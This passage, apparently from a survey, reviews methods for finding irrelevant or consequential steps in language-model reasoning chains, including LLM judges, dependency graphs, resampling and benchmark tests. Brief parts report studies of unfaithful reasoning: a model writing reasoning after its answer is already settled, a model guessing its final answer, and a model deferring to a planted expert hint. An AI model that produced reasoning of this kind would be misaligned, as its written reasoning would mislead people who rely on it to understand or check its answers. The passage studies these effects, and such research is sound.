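$$\text{validity}_i = p^i_{\text{positive}} + p^i_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{redundancy}_i = p^i_{\text{neutral}}.$$

With invented probabilities, three steps from the ticket problem would score as follows:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The discount is 4 dollars | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
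| Mr. Doe paid 400 dollars | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 12 × 40 = 470 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The two scores distinguish useless steps from false ones, which measuring information gain toward the correct answer might not do. Despite its name, the redundancy score covers any valid step that has no use, including irrelevant steps as well as repeated ones. PRM800K's neutral label also covers ambiguous and misleading steps, so a high redundancy score may mean only that a step resembles ones that annotators had doubts about.

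Xia and colleagues score a whole solution by the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any step. Using the highest redundancy score is risky in long chains. If each useful step has a 1% chance of a wrongly high redundancy score, and these errors are independent, a chain of 100 useful steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one such error. In their comparison, averaging the redundancy scores usually worked slightly better than taking the maximum.

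When Xia and colleagues applied the evaluator to solutions from several mathematics models, the Abel family had unusually high redundancy because its solutions often begin by restating the problem. The image rubric of Jiang and colleagues explicitly counts such restatements as relevant, so the two methods would score the same opening step differently. Redundancy was also higher in solutions with wrong answers. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model makes more attempts without progress when it is unsure how to solve a problem.

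Most process reward models, which developers train to score steps, have no neutral class. A typical one learns from labels $y = 1$ for correct steps and $y = 0$ for incorrect ones, by minimising

$$-\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the step is correct. Doe's bill and Benson's discount are both correct, so both have $y = 1$ and the loss is lowest when both score close to 1. Training therefore gives the model no reason to penalise a true but useless step. It might learn a slight penalty if useless steps often occur alongside errors, but that would be a side effect. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, one such model, Math-Shepherd, was barely better than chance at locating redundant steps.

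### Tracing a chain back from its answer

A dependency graph represents each step as a point, with an arrow to it from every earlier step it uses. To find the steps that don't contribute to the answer, one follows the arrows backwards from the answer and picks out the steps this doesn't reach.

On the ticket problem, a judge should list these dependencies:

| Step | Earlier steps it uses |
|---|---|
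| 1. Mr. Doe paid 400 dollars | none |
| 2. Mr. Benson's full price is 480 dollars | none |
| 3. The discount is 4 dollars | none |
| 4. Mr. Benson paid 480 − 4 = 476 dollars | 2 and 3 |

The search starts at step 4, reaches steps 2 and 3, and ends there, so only Doe's bill is flagged. If a later step used the 400 dollars for Benson's first ten tickets, the search would reach step 1 and keep it. The search can therefore account for later uses of a step, which a judge limited to earlier steps cannot do.

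Language models can list such dependencies fairly well. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. The researchers tested models against premises chosen by OpenAI's o1-preview, and disagreed with 4 of its choices when they manually checked 71 samples. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K, and 86% of the premises it listed were correct. On competition problems, it found 90%, but only 69% of those it listed were correct.

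Mukherjee and colleagues use these links to find errors, not irrelevant steps, so an extra premise does little harm, while a missing one can make a step impossible to verify. When looking for irrelevant steps, a missing link can make a useful step look irrelevant, and a single extra link from Doe's bill to step 4 would hide the irrelevant step. Nearly a third of the listed links are wrong on hard problems, so irrelevant steps could often be hidden this way.

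They also compared asking the judge for all of a step's premises in one call with asking it about each pair of steps separately. The pairwise method requires 4,950 judgments for a chain of 100 steps. It was also less accurate, because models often marked an indirect dependency as a direct one.

Searching the graph can miss drift even when the graph is perfect. If the question asks for p(8) but the chain calculates p(6), every step may lead to the wrong answer, in which case the search flags nothing. The search also flags a step that checks the answer if no later step uses it. A path to the answer shows that a step is part of the written argument, but not that it is about the question or worth writing.

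### CoTJudger

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, apply a graph to long chains from reasoning models, but they build it differently. Their procedure has five stages:

1. GPT-5 adjusts an initial division at line breaks so that each step contains one reasoning action.
2. It labels each step by its function, such as inference, verification, repetition, or "irrelevant or redundant".
3. It finds the steps that state an answer and checks the answer, except in programming, where the procedure runs the code.
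4. Fixed rules connect each step to the next, leave out irrelevant steps, and add shortcuts around confirmed checks, corrected errors and abandoned approaches.
5. A search lists the routes to a correct answer, and GPT-5 tests them from shortest to longest until it finds one that is enough to derive the answer.

If $|V|$ is the number of steps and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number on this shortest effective path, the redundancy ratio is

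$$R = \frac{|V| - L_{\text{eff}}}{|V|}.$$

On the ticket problem, the path should contain steps 2 to 4, which makes $R$ equal to 1/4, but this depends on how GPT-5 labels Doe's bill. If the label is "ordinary inference", the rules connect step 1 to step 2 and step 2 to step 3 only because they are adjacent. The only path then includes Doe's bill, and $R$ is zero. Unlike a graph of listed premises, this graph doesn't show that no later step uses the 400 dollars unless GPT-5's label already reflects it.

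Li and colleagues ran the procedure on 21 models, using 896 problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The table shows averages for six of the models.

| Model | Steps | Steps on shortest path | Redundancy ratio | Labelled irrelevant or redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 10.7 | 7.0 | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.5 | 9.1 | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 36.8% | 1.2% |
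| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 26.0 | 9.6 | 50.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 149.8 | 12.4 | 78.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 181.2 | 46.8 | 86.5% | 10.5% |

The last two columns differ widely. For DeepSeek-R1, 78% of steps were off the shortest path, but GPT-5 labelled only 3% irrelevant or redundant. Most of the extra steps were checks, repetitions, corrections and alternative approaches, which are usually about the question. So a high redundancy ratio is not evidence that a model has drifted from the question.

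In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 adds the first nine positive multiples of 5 and calculates 225 in step 8 of 21, then confirms the result by several other methods. The shortest path has 8 steps, but the only step that GPT-5 labels irrelevant or redundant is a remark that some people might count 0 as a multiple, and even this concerns the meaning of the question.

The comparison between models may not be entirely fair. Gemini-3-Pro used about 390 tokens per step, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-R1. Google usually provides a summary of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text. If the steps came from summaries while the token count covered the full reasoning, that would explain the gap. Gemini's redundancy would then be low partly because the summaries had removed repetition.

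Across models, surplus steps were least common at the start of a chain, stayed fairly steady through the middle, and rose sharply near the end. Li and colleagues also tracked changes between successive answers and found that distilled models, which learn to imitate a stronger model's output, were especially likely to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. Such a change is answer drift if the chain also ends on a wrong answer.

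To validate the procedure, they ran it three times on 2,688 chains. The steps, labels and detected answers were more than 92% consistent between runs, but the labels could be consistently wrong. They then had GPT-5 rewrite each shortest path without the final answer and gave the rewrite to the original model, which reached the same answer as before 95.1% of the time. This suggests the paths preserve enough of the reasoning to reach the answer. However, the paper doesn't report how often the model gives the same answer from the question alone, so some of these answers may not have depended on the path.

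### How much the judge should see

A judge given only the step can sometimes check its arithmetic but not its relevance, because a step like "480 − 4 = 476" could appear in many different problems. The prompt therefore needs to include at least the original question, and usually the earlier steps, to show where the numbers came from.

Showing the judge only the text up to the step it is judging has two advantages. The judge can work while the model is still writing, and it can't dismiss a reasonable attempt just because the attempt later failed. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* limits its judge to the preceding text to avoid this hindsight bias, and reports that the judge's verdicts then agreed better with human judgements. However, the judge can only estimate whether a step will be useful.

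A judge that sees the whole chain can check whether later steps used a result. This is better for shortening a finished solution, but it brings back the hindsight bias against reasonable attempts that failed.

More context can also make a judge miss errors. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, models that saw all the earlier steps too often called a step correct. Showing GPT-4o only the relevant premises raised its accuracy at classifying errors on GSM8K from 68.5% to 79.8%. But smaller models then rejected more correct steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sound chains fell from 91.9% to 65.4%. These results concern errors. Restricting the context would be harder when judging relevance, because a step's relevance depends on what comes after it as well as what it rests on.

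Giving the judge the correct answer helps when the problem is too hard for it to solve. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model can't fairly evaluate reasoning on a question it can't solve, so they provide human-checked key steps when scoring correctness. But the answer can mislead a judge that is scoring relevance. Suppose a chain applies the discount to all twelve of Benson's tickets, which would give a total of $456 instead of the correct $476. A judge given the correct answer may call the discount step irrelevant, although it is a mistaken attempt to answer the right question.

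A judge can be given the chain's own answer even when nobody knows the correct one. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) shows a judge two explanations of the same answer and asks which justifies it better. The prompt requires the judge to mark down steps that don't bear on the answer, and requires the facts to come from the problem or follow from it. Without the second requirement, a chain that consistently calculates p(6) could do well. This method identifies the better explanation but not the faulty step. Du and colleagues give their judges both the correct answer and the full response, but ask them to estimate each step's advantage, which is a different task that judges do poorly.

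All of these methods can evaluate text from a closed model if its developer releases the full chain and not just a summary. They need very different amounts of computation. For a chain of 100 steps with 30 tokens each, a judge that rereads the earlier steps for each verdict processes about 150,000 tokens, not counting the question or instructions. One call for the whole chain processes about 3,000. Storing the shared text between calls reduces the difference, but sampling several verdicts per step adds more computation. A trained evaluator such as ReasonEval can score all the steps in one pass, but someone must collect the labels, train the model and run it.

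## Resampling to see whether a step changes the answer

Similarity, information gain and judges all estimate a step's worth from the text. Resampling instead restarts the model that wrote the chain, many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. Each continuation to a final answer is called a rollout. If the step about Mr. Doe's 400 dollars confuses the model, a smaller share of rollouts should end on 476 dollars when they start after that step than when they start before it.

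Information gain is a similar before-and-after comparison, but it uses a scoring model's immediate prediction of the answer. In a rollout, the model finishes its reasoning before answering, so it can still catch a mistake or make a new one.

### Value and advantage

The value of a partial chain is the probability that a rollout from it ends on a chosen answer. If $s_t$ is the question with all the steps before step $a_t$, the step's advantage is the change in value when the step is added:

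$$V(s_t) = P(\text{answer} \mid s_t), \qquad A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t \text{ followed by } a_t) - V(s_t).$$

Both terms come from reinforcement learning. The table shows invented results for a weak model on the ticket problem, with 50 rollouts from each point.

| Rollouts start after | Rollouts that reach 476 | Estimated value | Advantage of the newest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 30 | 0.60 | |
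| Step 1 (Mr. Doe's bill) | 27 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Step 2 (480 dollars before discount) | 29 | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| Step 3 (discount of 4 dollars) | 48 | 0.96 | +0.38 |
| Step 4 (480 − 4 = 476) | 50 | 1.00 | +0.04 |

The advantages add up to the total change in value, here 0.40, just as information gains do.

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the chain gave. Du and colleagues call the second version self-advantage and use it for most of their analysis. As with information gain, the choice matters when the chain ends on a wrong answer. For example, a false discount step that leads to the wrong answer of 456 dollars has a positive self-advantage but a negative advantage toward the correct answer.

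A step's advantage is relative to what else the model might have written. The value before a step averages over every possible next step, weighted by how likely the model is to write it, so the advantages of those steps average to zero under the same weights. A step can have a positive advantage only if the model sometimes writes something worse in its place.

### Noise and cost

With 50 rollouts and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error of an estimated value is

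$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. The −0.06 for Doe's bill could easily be chance. Du and colleagues calculate that a comparison of two neighbouring points reliably detects a change only if it is about 0.28 or larger. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts from each point.

Resampling a chain of 100 steps takes about 5,000 rollouts at 50 per step. If each step has 30 tokens and each rollout is about as long as the rest of the original chain, the model generates about 7.5 million tokens to analyse a 3,000-token chain. That is about 50 times as many as a judge processes when it rereads the earlier steps for every verdict. Resampling also requires a model that can restart from any point in its own chain.

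### Finding the jumps

Du and colleagues get more precise estimates from 50 rollouts per step by pooling neighbouring steps. They assume that the value stays level for a while and then jumps, and they use a changepoint algorithm to find the jumps. The algorithm picks the breaks that best fit the estimated values, with a penalty for each break to avoid fitting noise. If the value is level for 25 steps, the estimate for that stretch uses 1,250 rollouts.

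A step counts as consequential if it changes the value by more than 0.1 in either direction with at least 95% probability, and if the algorithm can place the change at exactly one step. For self-advantage, 7,563 of 17,310 detected breaks met both conditions.

The data come from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With thinking mode off, each wrote 1,800 responses to 180 mathematics problems, from GSM8K to AIME. The smallest model also answered some of the problems with thinking mode on. To check the labels, the researchers split the rollouts from each point in half, found consequential steps with one half and tested them on the other, and 97% to 99% passed. When they compared neighbouring points one pair at a time instead, only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed.

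The labels are reliable partly because the method is conservative. In simulations, it found about half of the jumps of 0.15 and about three quarters of those of 0.2. It also never labels a change that the next step reverses. If Doe's bill misled the model but the next step corrected the error, the method would not label Doe's bill as consequential. Gradual changes cause the opposite error. When the simulated value rose evenly over five steps, the method usually attributed the rise to a single step.

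A step's wording may reveal little about its effect on the final answer. In one response to a geometry problem, a step about a possible error in the problem setup left the probability of reaching the chain's final answer unchanged. Another step, about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Consequential steps are rare. For the smallest model with thinking off, they made up 1.8% of steps in held-out responses from five of the problem sets and 2.3% in responses from the sixth, the AMC 23 competition. With thinking on, the share was about 0.5%. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a model already reaches its eventual answer 60% of the time from the question alone, the self-advantages in the chain add up to only 0.4. At most three steps can then exceed 0.1, however long the chain is, unless the value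 also falls along the way.

In correct responses written with thinking off, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the steps most likely to be consequential. These steps look the most wasteful if one judges a step only by whether a correct chain could have done without it. In incorrect responses, the statement of the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end.

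With thinking mode on, the value stayed high throughout in 61% of responses, up from 24% without it. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but that doesn't follow from the rollouts. The value at the start is the model's success rate on the problem, and every rollout from there includes a full chain of reasoning. So a model that always needs a page of working to solve a problem, and always gets it right, would also have a high value throughout.

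### Can a reader tell which steps are consequential?

Du and colleagues tested whether judges and trained critics could estimate a step's advantage from the text. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge was given the full response and the correct answer, and rated each step's self-advantage from −1 to 1. The critics were the same four models, further trained on the rollout results to predict the value after each step.

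A judge that called every step inconsequential would be right about 98% of the time, so accuracy is not a useful measure. The researchers instead used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a judge ranks the consequential steps near the top. A random ranking scores about 0.02. A perfect score of 1 is out of reach because the labels come from noisy estimates. To find a realistic maximum, they ranked the steps by advantages estimated from half of the rollouts and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. This noise ceiling was about 0.6.

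The best judge scored 0.065 on the held-out responses and 0.080 on AMC 23. The critics did much better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. The table gives the range across critics, and across both test sets where the researchers report them separately.

| Measure | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' area under the curve | 0.065–0.10 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
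| Consequential share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps | 0.08–0.29 | 0.55–0.72 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.56–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |

The judges were also better on incorrect responses, but even there fewer than a fifth of their most confident choices were consequential. On correct responses, the critics were not clearly better than the judges.

In a wrong response, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. This may explain some of the difference between correct and incorrect responses. The difference also disappears, relative to chance, when the target is advantage toward the correct answer, although the critics' scores are then lower overall.

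A judge could identify relevant steps correctly and still produce these results. Both self-checks in the geometry problem are relevant, but predicting their advantages requires knowing how often this particular model would have found the sign error without them. Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly shows how important a step is. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which supports this conclusion.

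### Comparing all the answers

Advantage tracks one answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare the whole distribution of final answers before and after a sentence. They studied 20 chains, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten competition problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model generated 100 rollouts from each sentence. Their resampling importance is the divergence

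$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(\text{answers before the sentence}) \,\|\, p(\text{answers after it})\big].$$

The divergence between the answer distributions before and after a step detects changes that advantage misses, including some that may not matter. Suppose the rollouts before a step give 476, 456 and 480 dollars with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rollouts after it give the same answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The advantage toward 476 is zero, but the divergence is 0.28 bits because probability has moved from one wrong answer, 456, to another, 480. Du and colleagues point out that the divergence also doesn't show whether a step moved the model toward the chosen answer or away from it.

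When a model resamples from just before a sentence, it often writes the same sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also calculate counterfactual importance, which uses only the rollouts whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They treat two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, the median in their data. This test has the usual weaknesses of embedding similarity, so "2 dollars off each of 2 tickets" and "2 dollars off each of 12 tickets" may well count as the same sentence. If the model nearly always repeats the original sentence, few rollouts remain to compare, and the researchers warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

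By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt matter most. If one instead interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, calculations appear most important, because a plan has little effect on the answer until the model carries it out.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, and the success rate of its rollouts falls. The rate rises sharply when the model decides, in sentence 13, to convert the number to decimal. It eventually finds the correct answer, 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet converted anything.

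A removed idea can also return later in the rollout. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) measures how many resamples it takes to keep the idea out, and calls this number the sentence's resilience. It then calculates importance from rollouts in which nothing similar appears after the cut. For the ticket problem, this would compare chains that work out the discount with chains that never do, rather than with chains that do it two lines later. The comparison is still imperfect, because chains that never return to an idea may differ in other ways too.

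Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. In tasks where the model had to decide how to act, sentences written by people or taken from other chains barely changed the decision on average, while sentences with a similar purpose that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. Planting text in a chain may therefore be a poor way to estimate the effect of the model's own steps. They consider the compute required for resampling its main limitation and recommend it for later analysis rather than live monitoring.

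### Potential

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use 128 rollouts at each point to estimate the probability that a model reaches the correct answer from a partial chain. They call this probability "potential", and it is the same quantity as value toward the correct answer.

Potential usually didn't rise steadily in chains that ended correctly, though the researchers had expected it to. On AIME 2024, between 15% and 45% of correct chains showed a steady rise, depending on the model. Between 36% and 62% contained a sharp rise, and between 5% and 41% a sharp fall. The researchers say sharp falls are more common in reasoning models, but their figures are mixed. The rate was 40% for Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, and 18% for Qwen3-32B, which is.

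In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B tries a well-known inequality on a problem about a box. The attempt is valid and relevant, but the resulting bound is too loose to solve the problem, and the potential drops sharply. The potential recovers when the model identifies a symmetry and then solves a cubic equation. Near the end, it jumps again at a simple arithmetic step that this model tends to get wrong. So a relevant and valid step can have a negative advantage, and the steps with the largest advantages aren't always the ones a person would find difficult.

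A large advantage doesn't show that the reasoning supports the answer either. In another chain, Qwen3-0.6B reasons at length without raising the potential. Nearly all of the gain comes when it gives the correct answer, 80, which the chain itself describes as a guess.

Potential also depends on the model that continues the chain. Giving a weaker model the first 20% of a stronger model's chain raised the weaker model's accuracy considerably, even when the two came from different families. Rollouts from a substitute model can therefore give misleading estimates of which steps mattered to the model that wrote the chain.

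### Necessary steps with no advantage

The main objection to advantage as a measure of importance is that it gives zero to logically necessary steps that the model would have produced anyway, as in the earlier Boolean example. Du and colleagues reply that zero is the right value for such a step, because we learn nothing new from it about the model's final answer. They add that advantage is most informative on problems that a model only sometimes solves, where we most need to know what made the difference between success and failure.

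The reply is convincing if the aim is to find where a chain's outcome was decided, but it doesn't help to find steps that could be deleted. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication that a model always gets right. The potential stays flat, but the model still has to do the multiplication.

An alternative is to compare a step with everything else the model might have written at that point, leaving out the step itself. Du and colleagues show that this leave-one-out advantage is

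$$A_{\text{LOO}} = \frac{A}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model writes the step. Suppose a model works out the correct discount 95% of the time and then reaches 476 dollars with a probability of 0.99. Otherwise it takes the discount off every ticket and reaches 476 with a probability of only 0.19. The value before the step is $0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.19 = 0.95$, so the correct discount has an advantage of 0.04 and isn't consequential. Its leave-one-out advantage is $0.04/0.05 = 0.80$.

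The formula is exact but hard to use. Applying it means deciding which differently worded steps count as the same, and if $p$ is close to 1, a small error in the advantage becomes a large error in the result. Du and colleagues did not test the formula.

An advantage near zero therefore doesn't show that a step is irrelevant. The model may have been certain to write the step, able to recover without it, or already sure to succeed. If every step with an advantage near zero were irrelevant, about 98% of the steps in these chains would be, including most of the calculations that produce the answers. A large advantage, positive or negative, shows that a step changed the model's chances of success, but not that it was about the question. Resampling is more useful once another check has found that a step is off the question. For example, Doe's bill is a distraction that lowers the model's chances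 if its advantage is clearly negative, but probably just extra text if its advantage is close to zero.

### Answers settled before the text ends

In some chains, no step affects the answer because the model settled on it before writing the chain. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems.

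They tried to predict the model's final answer from partial chains in three ways. They applied a probe, a small trained classifier, to the model's internal activations. They also used forced answering, which made the model choose an option immediately. In the third method, a separate language model was given only the text and identified which answer the chain had indicated, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, no method predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer well at first, and all three improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was less clear.

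In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On a question about what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, although the probe gives one answer a high probability from the beginning. This text is entirely about the question, so a relevance check should pass it, but it probably has little effect on the answer.

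The reader could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer, so its caution may explain part of the gap. A confident probe also shows only that the final answer can be predicted from the activations. Forced answering is more direct evidence because it tests whether the model itself can already give the answer.

Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared about half as often per step in the confident chains as in the others, so they are some evidence that a model is uncertain about a question. But they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence.

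A hint in the prompt can also settle the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. It wrote nearly as many steps as before, but only 15% of the responses contained a consequential one.

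### Commitment, verdict and drift

A chain can also have the opposite problem, where it reaches the right answer and then loses it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, analyse this with two probabilities. The commitment $\pi_t$ is the probability that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop at step $t$. The verdict $\Phi_t$, another name for value toward the correct answer, is the probability that it will answer correctly if it continues to the end. Forced answering estimates the commitment, and rollouts estimate the verdict.

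They define drift as the expected change in the commitment at the next step, given the chain so far:

$$b_t = \mathbb E[\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t \mid \text{chain up to } t].$$

Suppose a chain has just reached 476 dollars and would give that answer with probability 0.90 if it stopped now. This probability is its commitment to the answer. The next step has an 80% chance of confirming the result, which raises the commitment to 0.95, and a 20% chance of raising the possibility that the discount covers every ticket, which lowers it to 0.30. The expected commitment after the step is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82$, so the drift, or expected change, is −0.08. If the chain ends after that step, it gives 476 dollars with probability 0.82, so stopping now would make that answer 8 percentage points more likely.

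In general, the gap between the two probabilities equals all the drift still to come:

$$\Phi_t - \pi_t = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s \,\Big|\, \text{chain up to } t\Big].$$

The verdict already accounts for everything the model might write next, so its drift, or expected change, is always zero, whether continuing helps or hurts. A forecast of final correctness is therefore not enough to decide when to stop. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two chains both have a verdict of 50%, but stopping helps the one with a commitment of 75% and harms the one with a commitment of 25%.

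This drift also differs from answer drift, which happens in a particular chain. A chain with negative drift may still end correctly, and one with positive drift may lose a correct answer by chance. Both kinds of drift can occur while the model stays on the subject of the question.

To measure how often continuing does harm, Zhou and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and interrupted its chains on MATH-500 every 512 tokens. They selected the first early point at which each chain gave a correct answer, without looking at how the chain ended. The model then continued four times from each of the 379 selected points. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct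 one. Most of the harm therefore came from a few problems, and a rule that stopped every chain at its best point would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points.

In another test, the researchers chose 90 of these points and inserted a sentence that claimed there was an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately, only 32.2% of its answers were correct. When the model continued reasoning, 93.6% of the chains ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The false claim greatly weakened the model's commitment to its answer but barely changed its final accuracy. Yang and colleagues found much larger losses when they inserted whole unhelpful thoughts at the start of a chain. Recovery may have been easier in this test because the model had already written reasoning that led to the correct answer.

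Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy often seems to fall as chains get longer. Suppose three of four chains have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. The researchers separated this effect from changes in the answers by following the same chains over time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Chains finishing and leaving the group lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while changes to the answers in the chains still running raised it by 8.5.

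The same pattern appeared in five other models and on a second set of problems, but all the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all the problems were mathematical. The result is also less certain for very long chains. When the limit was 16,384 tokens, answers within the same chains improved by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8.

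## How detectors are tested

To measure how well a detector finds irrelevant steps, researchers need chains in which they already know where those steps are. They can either insert irrelevant steps themselves, for example by adding Mr. Doe's 400-dollar bill to a solution that otherwise calculates only what Mr. Benson paid, or have people label the steps in chains that models wrote.

Planting bad steps in a chain takes little effort and gives the exact position of each one. Comparing the same chain with and without a planted step also isolates that step's effect on the detector. But the researchers decide what the bad steps look like and how common they are, so a detector that does well on them may do worse on the steps that models write on their own. This method also treats every original step as useful, which isn't always true. Human labels cover the steps that models write on their own,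 with bad steps at their natural frequency. But irrelevant steps are rare, labelling is slow, and people often disagree about which steps help.

Golovneva and colleagues used both designs to test ROSCOE, their suite of similarity and entailment scores. They damaged half of their reference material in 12 ways, such as repeating a step or shuffling its numbers. Separately, five experts rated chains from language models, both as a whole and step by step. Prasad and colleagues used those ratings to test their own suite, ReCEval, which includes information gain. They also inserted harder errors, including sentences irrelevant to the problem.

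### Ranking sound and damaged chains

Both groups report Somers' D, which measures how well a detector's scores separate sound chains from damaged ones. If $S$ is the score, $E$ is 1 for a sound chain and 0 for a damaged one, and $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, then

$$D = \frac{\tau(E,S)}{\tau(E,E)}.$$

Each sound chain is paired with each damaged chain, and $D$ is the share of pairs in which the sound chain scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. Suppose three sound chains score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two damaged ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The sound chain scores higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so $D$ is 4/6, or about 0.67.

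Kendall's correlation alone understates a good detector's performance when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 chains are damaged, only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain one damaged and one undamaged chain, so even a perfect detector would have a $\tau$ of about 0.18. Dividing by $\tau(E,E)$ corrects for this by giving a perfect detector a score of 1.

The table compares the two suites on useless steps. The human label covers both redundant and irrelevant information.

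| Chains | Fault | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, planted faults | Irrelevant sentence | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| | Paraphrased step | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| | Exact repetition | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K, human labels | Redundant or irrelevant information | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| | Repetition | 0.87 | 0.87 |

ReCEval is better at detecting irrelevance in both tests, but its lead is much smaller on real chains. If no scores are tied, a $D$ of 0.54 means that the detector ranks 77% of pairs correctly, and 0.67 means about 84%. On the human-labelled chains, the corresponding figures are about 76% and 78%. Both suites contain several scores, and Prasad and colleagues report whichever worked best for each fault. Someone who has to choose a score in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

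ROSCOE caught repeated steps more easily than irrelevant ones in both tests, as did ReCEval on GSM8K. This makes sense because a detector can find a repeated step by comparing steps with each other, but needs some idea of the solution to recognise an irrelevant one. On EntailmentBank, ReCEval caught both kinds about equally well, probably because neither makes the answer easier to predict.

The GSM8K figures for repetition may be based on few examples. ROSCOE's contradiction scores correlated with repetition at 0.98, even though repeating a step does not contradict anything.

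Somers' D also doesn't show whether a detector identified the irrelevant step. It evaluates the ranking of whole chains, and a chain with an irrelevant step may rank low because of a different step. It doesn't evaluate a threshold either, although anyone who wants to flag steps has to set one.

### Planted steps in grade-school problems

Lee and Yu built the RIV-GSM8K benchmark to test CAID. It requires each evaluator to keep or reject individual steps. The benchmark contains 7,473 solutions to GSM8K problems, each with one of five kinds of unnecessary material: an exact duplicate, a paraphrase, an operation split into many small steps, a circular check, or irrelevant remarks. A program made the duplicates, and GPT-4o was instructed to write the rest without advancing the solution.

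Lee and Yu checked 30 GPT-4o-written examples of each kind. Twenty-nine of the irrelevant remarks, all 30 circular checks and 26 of the split operations met the requirements. One failure in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%.

The table gives the percentage of planted steps that each evaluator kept, so lower is better. The last column instead gives the percentage of original steps that each evaluator kept in the chains with irrelevant remarks, so higher is better if those steps were useful.

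| Evaluator | Duplicate | Paraphrase | Split | Circular | Irrelevant | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97 | 95 | 94 | 86 | 97 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 84 | 89 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 95 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 86 | 89 | 82 | 91 | 85 | 92 |
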